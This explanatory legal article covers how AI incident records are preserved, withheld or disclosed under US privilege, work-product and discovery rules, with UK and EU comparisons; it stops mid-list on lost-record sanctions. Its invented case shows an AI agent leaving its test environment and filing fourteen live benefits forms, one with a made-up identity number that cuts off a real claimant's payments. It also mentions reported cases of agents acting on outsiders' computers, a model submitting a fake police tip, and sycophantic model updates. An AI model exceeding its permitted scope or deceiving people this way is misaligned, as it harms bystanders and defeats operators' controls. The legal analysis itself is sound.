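# Legal protection of AI incident records and learning from failures

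## AI incidents, the records they leave and who may demand them

When an AI system fails, the company that built it usually has automatic logs, messages between engineers, a chronology and an analysis of what went wrong. Engineers need these records to prevent the next failure. Plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors may also want them, because they can prove what the company knew and when. The legal protection of AI incident records is the body of rules that determines what a company must keep, what it may withhold, and what others may do with the records once they have them. These rules matter most in the United States, where the parties to a lawsuit can demand far more of each other's documents than in most of Europe.

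Aviation and medicine have faced the same problem for decades: candid records of failures help people learn from them, but can also be used in court. The problem became pressing for AI in 2026, when several developers disclosed that agents (AI systems that take actions on their own, such as browsing websites or running code) had acted on outsiders' computers during testing. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance on handling such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies want developers to preserve evidence and analyse causes. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed,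 when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which is as useful to an opponent in court as to an engineer.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit its operator set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. An incident record is any log, message, timeline, analysis or report that documents an incident or a near miss.

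Other definitions are narrower, and they differ mainly on whether harm has to occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to, also accepts "near harm" events. Statutes in the European Union, California and New York use their own, narrower terms.

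The three US agencies define incidents by a failure of control instead of by harm. Their term, "SI control incident", covers significant actions by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for advanced AI. If an attacker steered the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and exclude it. NIST uses "incidents" differently in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin issued two weeks later, where the word includes attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse.

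These differences determine what a company records. If an AI agent escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it, the US agencies would count this as an incident and the OECD would not. A company that records only harm would have no record of it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also distinguishes events from hazards, which are conditions of a system that exist before anything happens, such as a badly set network rule.

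### One failure, five documents

An invented case, similar to episodes that developers disclosed in 2026, illustrates the legal questions. A developer is training an agent to fill in official forms and tests it on a practice copy of a public benefits website. One night in June the copy fails to load. The agent searches for the page, finds the real website and submits fourteen forms there before an engineer stops it. One form contains a made-up identity number that happens to belong to a real claimant, and the benefits office suspends her payments for five weeks.

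The failure leaves five documents:

1. The action log. Software writes it automatically, with a time for every page the agent opened, every tool it used and every form it sent.
2. The March message. The next morning an engineer writes to a colleague: "we saw this in March." An earlier version of the agent had tried to reach the same website in March, and a network filter had stopped it. Nobody wrote that up at the time.
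3. The timeline. An operations manager lists when the practice copy failed, when the first form went out, when the engineer noticed and when the company told the benefits office. It contains no opinions.
4. The root-cause analysis. This is a written inquiry into why the failure happened and what would prevent another. Its finding is that a team loosened the network filter in May to run a different test and never restored it. It recommends a fixed list of permitted addresses and an alarm.
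5. The memo to counsel. An executive describes the events to the company's lawyer and asks what the company owes the claimant and the benefits office.

A developer that followed the federal guidance would hold much more than this. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by practising lawyers in the National Law Review, says the agencies want tamper-resistant logs from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a task). The agencies also want developers to prepare an after-action report and to preserve, so far as an investigation needs them, the model's weights, its intermediate versions and the actions that safeguards rejected.

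The developer does not hold the only evidence, since the benefits office has its own server logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises outsiders to rely on logs that the agent cannot reach and to treat the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence. If the developer wrote nothing down, evidence of the event would therefore still exist, and the developer would mostly lose the record that supports its own account.

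### Why counting harm is not enough

Counting failures is the simplest way to learn from them, and several public databases try to do this for AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a case must pass to enter such a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise an AI failure behind it. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach a person who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than two in a hundred would enter the database. The cases that do enter tend to be dramatic, reported in English, and brought by vocal and well-resourced victims. The claimant in the invented case would probably never learn that an AI agent was involved in her missing payments.

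Companies see more incidents than the public does, but their automatic monitors also miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Even a complete count of incidents would show only how often systems fail, and engineers need to know the causes to prevent a repeat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into three kinds. System factors lie in how the developer built the agent, such as training that rewarded completed forms above everything else. Contextual factors lie in the situation, such as a practice copy of a website failing to load while the live site was within reach. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in the agent's own processing, as when it mistakes the live site for the practice copy. Each kind calls for a different repair. If the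 reasoning trace shows that the agent recognized the live site and carried on, a clearer label on the practice copy will not help much.

Outsiders can rarely test such explanations, because public databases usually lack reasoning traces and other sensitive material. Developers can also struggle to explain failures. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Investigators cannot always reproduce a failure either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Investigators may therefore never recover evidence they did not save at the time.

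A common method of root-cause analysis is to keep asking why. IT Brew's *How to conduct a postmortem that makes a company better* describes a security executive who asks "5 whys" after a breach so that his team gets past the superficial answer. In the invented case, the questions might go as follows. Why did the forms reach a live website? The agent could open the website. Why could the agent open it? The filter was loose. Why was the filter loose? A team had loosened it in May and forgotten about it. Why did nobody on that team worry? They had no document showing that the same filter had stopped an agent two months before.

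So the failure to record the near miss is part of the cause. The developer could have learned almost everything it learned in June from the March event, which had no victim. Hoefer argues for recording close calls because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them.

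### Who wants the records, and how they can get them

The claimant who lost her payments can sue. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence, her lawyers could ask for all five documents if the case were in a US federal court. The benefits office could also sue, but it may get some of the material without doing so. The federal guidance encourages developers to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that in October 2026 Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

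If the share price falls, shareholders may sue the company for misleading them about its safeguards, and they can seek its records through discovery if the claim survives an early motion to dismiss. Shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, can also demand to inspect its books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Since a 2025 amendment, this right has mainly covered formal documents such as board minutes and board papers. Shareholders can therefore use it to obtain a root-cause analysis that went to the board before a vote much more easily than the March message.

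Public authorities can demand records without waiting for a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection regulator, can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels documents and answers while the agency is still deciding whether to bring a case. Some statutes require developers to report certain incidents without being asked. Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena or, if a judge finds probable cause, a search warrant. A congressional committee can subpoena records for its legislative work, and the House or Senate can hold a company in contempt if it refuses.

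Insurers rely on contract. A liability policy typically obliges the company to report claims promptly and cooperate with the insurer's investigation, and a company that gives a false answer on its application can lose its cover. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new federal definitions to appear in insurance questionnaires, and a company's answer about near misses would then have financial consequences.

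Other developers may have the best safety reason to read the root-cause analysis, since their agents may fail in the same way, but they have the weakest claim to it because outside litigation or a contract they generally cannot compel disclosure and depend on voluntary sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes such sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from formal reporting to an authority. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the channel's use unclear.

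These readers want different things, and a system that serves one can discourage another from taking part. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and concluded that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. Their example is a voluntary scheme in which companies report to an agency that can also fine them. If the prospect of a fine deters companies from reporting, the agency can't learn from those incidents.

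### What a record can prove

Most claims by injured people rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss. (Whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger who lost only money is contestable.) Much then depends on whether the company had notice, meaning that it knew of the danger or that a reasonable company in its place would have known. The March message is direct evidence of knowledge, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

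A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 federal appeals case, shows why notice matters so much. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a permanent network filter costs $20,000 and an escape would cause $1 million of damage. If engineers reasonably put the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected loss is $10,000 and leaving the filter out looks defensible. After the March near miss, they ought to put the chance at perhaps 5%, which raises the expected loss to $50,000 and makes the same omission look negligent. Juries seldom work with explicit figures, but lawyers on both sides use the same reasoning. The near miss is evidence about P, and the root-cause analysis, which identifies a cheap repair, is evidence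 about B.

Published guidance can also set the standard of care. The National Law Review piece predicts that the federal practices will become the benchmark for reasonable conduct even though they are voluntary. This is a forecast by lawyers, not a ruling, but courts often look to industry guidance when deciding what reasonable care required.

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, require more than carelessness. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for the safety of others. Against a company, she must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent. A vice-president's reply that the filter could wait until after the product launch might be enough, but one engineer's remark to another would not. In the classic example, *Grimshaw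 v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, relying in part on Ford's own crash tests.

The same records can also help the defence. The action log may show that an engineer stopped the agent within minutes, and the timeline may show that the company alerted the benefits office the next morning. If someone had written up the March event and made the filter permanent, the record of that work would be the developer's best evidence. But an engineer has to write her account before anyone knows which side it will help.

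### Four separate questions

Asking whether an incident record is "protected" combines four questions, which can have different answers for the same document.

A developer that expects a lawsuit or an investigation must stop deleting relevant material, and some laws require it to keep records even when it expects neither. Action logs are the records most at risk because many systems delete them on a schedule.

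The developer has the strongest claim to withhold the memo to counsel, because attorney-client privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice. It has almost no claim to withhold the March message. The root-cause analysis falls somewhere between them, and whether the developer must hand it over may depend on who commissioned it and why.

A judge can order a company to give a document to its opponent in a lawsuit and later refuse to admit it as evidence, for instance because it would inflame the jurors far more than it would inform them.

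Incident records can become public with or without a lawsuit. A plaintiff who obtains the incident timeline in discovery may be free to publish it unless the judge has issued a protective order. If the developer sends its root-cause analysis to a federal agency, a journalist can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies.

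## Attorney-client privilege and work product in incident investigations

A developer that wants to keep an incident record from an opponent in a US lawsuit usually relies on attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection is a qualified right to withhold material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Lawyers often claim both for the same document, but courts apply a different test to each, and a root-cause analysis can fail both.

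The company has to justify each claim. Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that a party in federal court must disclose basic details of each document it withholds, such as the author, recipients, date and subject. If the opponent objects, the judge may read the document in private before ruling. The opponent therefore usually learns that a root-cause analysis exists, even if it never reads it.

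### What the two rules protect

*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) sets out the elements of attorney-client privilege. There must be a communication that the client treats as confidential. It must generally pass between a client and a lawyer, or an agent of either, and its purpose must be to facilitate legal services. If an engineer copies the company's lawyer into a message about resetting a network filter, the message fails the last requirement because she isn't asking for legal help.

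When the client is a company, courts must also decide which employees' communications are privileged. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this question under federal law in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and, with outside lawyers, interviewed employees. The Internal Revenue Service then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to a "control group" of senior people who direct the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees can also get a company into legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need.

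An engineer's answers to the developer's lawyers about the June escape can therefore be privileged, even though she has no say in the company's legal strategy. But the U.S. Supreme Court said that a client may withhold only its communications with its lawyers, not the underlying facts. The claimant's lawyers could not ask the engineer what she told counsel, but they could ask her under oath whether an earlier agent had tried to reach the benefits website in March. In that case, Upjohn had given the tax authorities a list of the employees who spoke to its lawyers, and the authorities had already interviewed about 25 of them.

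State law, rather than *Upjohn*, normally governs privilege when the claim arises under state law, as a negligence claim does. Illinois, for example, still uses a control-group test.

The privilege can also cover an expert who helps a lawyer understand the client's information. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the source of this extension, a federal appeals court compared an accountant working with a tax lawyer to an interpreter. According to Roth and Wexler, the expert's involvement must be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the legal consultation, and some courts demand more. A forensic specialist who explains action logs to the developer's lawyers could qualify. An executive who asks a chatbot about the company's liability runs a greater risk that the exchange won't be privileged. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's legal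 queries to Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. Roth and Wexler think the judge should have asked whether the exchange was necessary to get a lawyer's help.

Work-product protection comes from a separate rule, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3). It covers documents that a party or its representative, including a consultant or insurer, prepares in anticipation of litigation, so a lawyer need not have written them. An opponent can still obtain such a document by showing that it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories from disclosure. In *Upjohn* the Court required a much stronger showing for lawyers' interview notes, because what a lawyer chooses to write down reveals what the lawyer thinks is important.

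The substantial need exception may matter more for AI than for many other products. Someone suing a car manufacturer can often buy the same part and test it. Someone suing an AI developer cannot rerun the agent if the developer has replaced that version of the model, and even the same system may behave differently the second time. The claimant could therefore argue that she has no substitute for the tests the developer ran just after the incident.

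### Documents that serve both lawyers and engineers

A root-cause analysis may serve both engineers and lawyers, and courts disagree about how important the legal purpose must be for attorney-client privilege to cover it.

Most federal appeals courts that have addressed the question decide whether a communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, adopted this test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021, amended 2022), a dispute over legal and tax advice. The court worried that a looser test would encourage companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision" in the hope of avoiding scrutiny.

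The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had taken a broader view of the privilege in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a case about a defence contractor's internal investigation. Hughes Hubbard's *Defense Industry Alert Righting the Ship* explains that the trial judge had ordered the contractor to hand over its files because it had carried out a "compliance investigation" under regulatory law and its own corporate policy. The D.C. Circuit overturned that order. WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney Client Privilege* quotes the new standard, under which the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The judges thought that when a company had two purposes, it was often impossible to identify one as primary.

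The Ninth Circuit saw merit in this reasoning but left open whether to adopt it. It expected the two tests to produce different results only in close cases, such as when the legal purpose is just as significant as the business one. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, heard argument in January 2023 and then dismissed the case without ruling. The same root-cause analysis could therefore be privileged in Washington, D.C., and open to discovery in San Francisco. A party that loses the privilege argument may not have to disclose the whole document. According to a note by the law firm Troutman, the trial judge in the Ninth Circuit case let the firm that held the documents black out the legal advice in them.

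Work-product protection depends on why a document was created. Under the "because of" test, as the Ninth Circuit describes it, a document qualifies if the company created it because of anticipated litigation and would not otherwise have created it in substantially similar form. Litigation does not have to be the main motive, so this test is broader than the primary-purpose test. The second condition is harder to meet, because a developer that investigates every escape as a matter of safety policy would probably have written much the same analysis even if a lawsuit had been unlikely. The federal guidance of October 2026 further weakens the developer's position because it recommends an after-action report whether or not a lawsuit is expected.

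### How courts have treated data-breach reports

The closest comparison for AI incidents is a line of rulings on reports that outside investigators wrote after data breaches. Four of these rulings involve the retailer Target, the bank Capital One, the law firm Clark Hill, and the convenience store chain Rutter's. In each case, lawyers had hired the investigator, and the company tried to withhold the results from people suing over the breach.

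| Case | Who received the report | Link to ordinary business | Second investigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Target's lawyers and a task force that assisted them | The work was to inform legal advice | Yes, by a separate team | Largely protected |
| Capital One (2020) | The board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm | Much the same services as in a contract that predated the breach | No separate outside report | Disclosure ordered |
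| Clark Hill (2021) | The firm's leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | Detailed advice on improving security | Claimed, but without evidence | Disclosure ordered |
| Rutter's (2021) | The company itself | The contract asked whether hackers had reached sensitive data, and how much | Not a factor in the ruling | Disclosure ordered |

Hiring the investigator through lawyers was not enough in any of the three cases that the companies lost. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, the security company that investigated its breach. Debevoise, the law firm that Capital One hired after the breach, notes in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) that the bank paid for the investigation from a fund for "business critical" expenses. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written a similar report without any litigation.

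Clark Hill told the court that it had run two investigations, one for its lawyers and one to keep the business going. The court found no evidence that the business investigator had done any work on the incident. It also found that the firm had wanted the other investigator's cybersecurity expertise more than legal advice. Clark Hill lost even though the court was in Washington, D.C., where the generous *Kellogg* test applies. The choice between the two purpose tests may therefore matter less than evidence of how the company used the report.

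In the Rutter's case, the contract described a factual inquiry, and a company witness testified that he had not expected a lawsuit when the investigation began. This hurt the work-product claim, which requires the company to have actually anticipated litigation. The attorney-client claim failed because the report set out facts and did not seek or give legal advice.

Target did better because it actually ran two investigations. One team investigated the breach in the ordinary course of business, while another gathered information the company's lawyers needed to advise it. The plaintiffs could obtain materials from the ordinary investigation, which made it easier for the court to protect the other. Even so, the court ordered Target to produce emails in which its chief executive updated the board, because the emails contained no requests for legal advice.

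According to Debevoise, courts have become less willing to protect investigation records just because a lawyer was involved. In a 2017 case, a court protected a report on a breach at Experian, a credit-reporting company, partly because the investigator had delivered it to outside counsel first. That year, another court refused to protect Mandiant's work for the insurer Premera. Mandiant's tasks had stayed the same, except that it now reported to lawyers and labelled its messages as privileged. Debevoise calls this a Catch-22 for companies, because an investigator who already knows their systems can respond faster but is more likely to look like an ordinary contractor.

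AI developers will often find it difficult to copy Target by assigning a second team to their lawyers, because the engineers who understand a model may be the only people able to investigate it. A developer could instead commission an engineering analysis without claiming privilege and have its lawyers assess liability separately. This would protect the lawyers' assessment but leave the engineering analysis open to discovery.

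Some law firms recommend making the lawyers' version less useful to engineers. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* advises companies to limit repair recommendations in documents that lawyers direct and to give operational staff separate summaries. For an AI developer, that would mean leaving the fixed list of permitted addresses and the alarm out of the protected report. Some lawyers go further and tell investigators not to write a final report, according to interviews with people who respond to breaches in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

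### Testing AI systems under privilege

Developers also try to protect the tests they run before anything goes wrong. *Mobley v. Workday* (2026) is an important early ruling on such a claim. Job applicants are suing Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its AI screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege covered all three.

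Workday showed more than a lawyer's instruction to run the tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge relied on three representations by the company: its lawyers had curated the data, the overall purpose was legal advice, and it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also given access only to people who needed the material for legal advice.

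The applicants argued that test data consists of facts, which *Upjohn* does not protect. The judge answered that *Upjohn* concerned what employees told lawyers, not data sets that lawyers had assembled. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she relied on a 2004 ruling that separated raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Favro, in *AI Governance*, justifiably calls the outcome "striking". The finding that a tool favours one group over another looks much more like a fact about the tool than a lawyer's thinking.

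Houston Harbaugh also reports that the district judge left the ruling in place on 24 June 2026 and called it well reasoned. Other courts do not have to follow it, and it may help little with incident records, because action logs exist before any lawyer selects anything from them. *Mobley* would fit better if lawyers chose past situations, asked engineers to run the agent through them again, and used the results to advise the company.

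Developers face the same choice with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke argue for privilege in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. Thorough testing produces extensive records that can prove a company had notice of a flaw, so companies that fear a lawsuit have a reason to document less. Eichen and colleagues think privilege is most likely to apply when the testing concerns a particular legal risk, such as copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring. They recommend separate teams for legal and business testing.

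Their advice also shows why privilege is a poor fit for much safety testing. A test of whether an agent can escape its environment is useful to any developer, whether or not its lawyers need the results. To preserve privilege, the company would have to restrict the findings to a small group and be cautious about publishing them or giving them to regulators, since disclosure usually waives the privilege. Engineers on other teams might then repeat the mistake. Eichen and colleagues also point out that privilege doesn't stop opponents from questioning employees about what the system can do, even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report.

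Legal requirements to test add another difficulty. Houston Harbaugh warns that rules pushing employers towards regular bias audits make it easier for a plaintiff to argue that a test was done for compliance. The trial judge in *Kellogg* reasoned similarly, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning, so whether the test is protected may again depend on where the lawsuit takes place.

### How a company can lose a valid claim

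The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's services to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer does not know about the plan. Conversations with a lawyer about past wrongdoing remain privileged, because people need legal advice most when they may have broken the law.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied this exception in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta, which accuses the company of misleading the public about harm to young users of its platforms. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to block or change findings from internal research to limit the company's liability, and she ruled that Meta could not withhold certain communications between its lawyers and researchers. Meta described the exchanges as routine legal advice and denied that anyone had destroyed research.

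The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts, but it may be relevant to AI developers because they do similar research into the harm their products cause. Lawyers can properly ask engineers to write accurately and avoid speculation. Shumaker, for example, recommends "clear, factual, and restrained" writing. But if a lawyer tells an engineer to remove the March near miss from the root-cause analysis before the company describes its safeguards to the benefits office, the company would be using legal advice to mislead the office, and a judge could order it to disclose both the advice and the original draft.

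A company can also lose the privilege by relying on protected material in court. Lawyers call this putting the advice "at issue". A party may not use part of its legal advice to support its case and hide the rest.

A court applied this rule to OpenAI in the copyright litigation that authors and publishers brought against it in New York. In 2022 the company had deleted two datasets of books taken from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated works. It first said it deleted them because it was no longer using them, but later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce internal communications about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had waived the privilege by changing its explanations, and that a company that claims to have acted in good faith puts its state of mind in dispute. OpenAI asked the district judge to set the order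 aside, and other courts need not follow it.

Merely mentioning an investigation is usually safer. The D.C. Circuit returned to the Kellogg Brown & Root dispute in 2015 and rejected the argument that the company had waived privilege by referring to its internal investigation in court papers. Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney Client Privilege Again* (2015) concluded that the ruling left much less room for such arguments. In *Mobley* the applicants pointed to a public "AI Fact Sheet" in which Workday said it tested for bias. The judge found no waiver, because Workday had only mentioned the tests' existence outside the litigation.

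The developer in the invented case could therefore tell the press that it had investigated the escape. But if it told the court that the investigation proved it had taken reasonable care, it would probably have to produce the analysis. So a developer that structures its whole investigation as legal advice may be unable to use the results in its own defence.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

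In the leading English case, *Waugh v. British Railways Board*, reported in 1980, a widow sued after her husband, a railway employee, died in a collision between locomotives. Soon after the accident, the Board had prepared an internal report whose heading said it was for the Board's solicitor. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that the Board wanted the report both to prevent further accidents and to prepare for litigation. It held that the widow could have the report because litigation was not the dominant purpose.

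Under *Waugh*, English law therefore does not protect a report prepared equally for safety and litigation. *Kellogg* would protect a report if legal advice and safety were equally significant purposes, although that case concerned attorney-client privilege and *Waugh* concerned the English counterpart of work-product protection. The English rule on legal advice is also narrower than the rule in *Upjohn*. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated only employees authorised to seek or receive legal advice as the client. A junior engineer's interview with the company's lawyers may therefore lack protection unless the company was already preparing mainly for litigation.

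In European Commission competition investigations, the EU has a stricter rule about which lawyers' communications are privileged. During a 2003 inspection, Commission officials copied emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer of the Akzo Nobel chemicals group. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the emails were not privileged, even though the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar. It reasoned that an employee depends too closely on the company to give independent advice. The protection extends only to independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, so communications with an American law firm may not be privileged either. Member states set their own rules for national proceedings. A developer that operates in several countries therefore cannot assume that a memo to its US general counsel will be privileged everywhere.

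### Which of the five documents are protected

In a US federal court, the five documents from the invented case would probably fare as follows:

1. The action log has no protection. Software created it in the ordinary course of business, and it records facts. Sending a copy to a lawyer would not change this.
2. The March message has almost none. One engineer wrote it to another without asking for legal advice. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the court judged Slack messages one at a time, Favro reports, and ordered the company to produce several from a channel that it had set up for legal advice. Moving the message to such a channel would therefore not have protected it.
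3. The timeline is also likely to be open to discovery, since an operations manager wrote it to record events. If a lawyer had asked for a separate chronology to prepare for the claimant's lawsuit, that version could be work product, but the dates and events in it would remain discoverable.
4. The root-cause analysis is the hardest to classify. If engineers wrote it under the company's normal safety policy, the developer would probably have to produce it. If lawyers commissioned it to advise on liability, restricted who could read it and left the engineers to write their own analysis, it would have a good chance of protection. An analysis that tries to serve both groups could turn on whether the court follows *Kellogg* or the primary-purpose test.
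5. The memo to counsel is privileged if the executive sent it in confidence to get legal advice. Her account of the loosened filter stays private, but the claimant's lawyers can still ask her under oath who loosened the filter and when. If she attached the March message, the developer would still have to produce the original.

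## Discovery and the duty to preserve records

Privilege determines what a developer may withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. Other rules cover which records the developer must preserve, how much the opponent can demand, and what a jury may see. A developer that mishandles a record can lose a case over it, even if the record itself would have done little harm.

Disputes over lost records often depend on dates. Suppose that in the invented case, the developer's systems delete action logs after 90 days. The network filter stopped the agent on 20 March, so the logs of that near miss will be deleted on 18 June. The agent escapes on the night of 10 June, and the engineer writes "we saw this in March" the next morning. The company then has a week to stop the deletion.

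### When the duty begins

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence comes from case law and begins when a company can reasonably anticipate litigation, even if nobody has sued or threatened to. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the committee note on the current federal rule for lost electronic records. The committee wrote that judges deciding when the duty began should consider how far the company was on notice that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant to it. It also warned against hindsight, because early events may reveal little about the eventual lawsuit.

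The March near miss probably did not trigger the duty to preserve records, since nobody outside the company had lost anything, but the June escape probably did. The latest plausible start date for the duty is the day the company learned that a real claimant had lost her payments, but her lawyers could argue that it began on 11 June, when the company told a public agency that its agent had filed false forms.

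Until the duty begins, a company may delete records on any schedule unless another law or a contract requires it to keep them. With a 30-day schedule, this developer would have deleted the March logs on 19 April, and the claimant could not have complained about the deletion in her lawsuit. The law on lost evidence therefore gives a company little reason to keep records of near misses, even though those may be the records its engineers need most.

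Some AI statutes set their own retention periods, and the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends keeping detailed logs. Breaking such a rule does not necessarily mean that a company breached its duty to preserve records for a private lawsuit. The committee noted that a company may have to keep a record for an unrelated reason without owing the same duty to the person suing it.

### The litigation hold

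Once the duty begins, the company should issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant. Lawyers usually send it to the employees most likely to have such material and ask the technical staff to suspend automatic deletion. For the June escape, the hold should cover the action logs, reasoning traces, history of the network filter's settings and engineers' chat messages.

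It should also cover the agent itself. The engineers will want to retrain or replace it quickly, which could destroy the version that failed. The rule requires reasonable steps, and judges consider cost. Saving one copy of the model with its settings from that night is easy to justify, but saving every intermediate version of every model for years may not be.

Most hold notices don't mention employees' own use of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI, eDiscovery, and Privilege* (2026). *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) advises companies to find out where employees use AI tools, what each tool retains and what the vendor holds. If an engineer pastes the June logs into a chatbot and asks what went wrong, the company may have to keep both her question and the answer.

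### The ChatGPT preservation order

A judge can order a company to preserve records it would normally delete. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the news organizations suing the company worried that it was losing evidence whenever users deleted their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, until further order, all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

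OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order stopped this for free and paid consumer accounts, the Team plan for smaller businesses, and most customers who built products on OpenAI's models. It did not affect the Enterprise and education plans or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. One user tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance. Judge Wang refused his request and rejected the comparison. District Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case, left the order in place in June.

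The parties later agreed to end the preservation order, and Judge Wang approved their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the news organizations identified. For over four months, a dispute about newspaper articles had prevented OpenAI from deleting the private conversations of people around the world. A developer whose agents handle customers' emails or medical forms could face the same conflict after an incident. If it could isolate the relevant logs, a judge would have less reason to order it to keep everything.

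### When records are lost

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records in federal lawsuits. It applies only if the company had a duty to preserve the record, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. The judge then has two sets of powers:

- If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. Examples are letting both sides tell the jury about the deletion, or barring the company from using a particular piece of evidence that the lost record might have contradicted.
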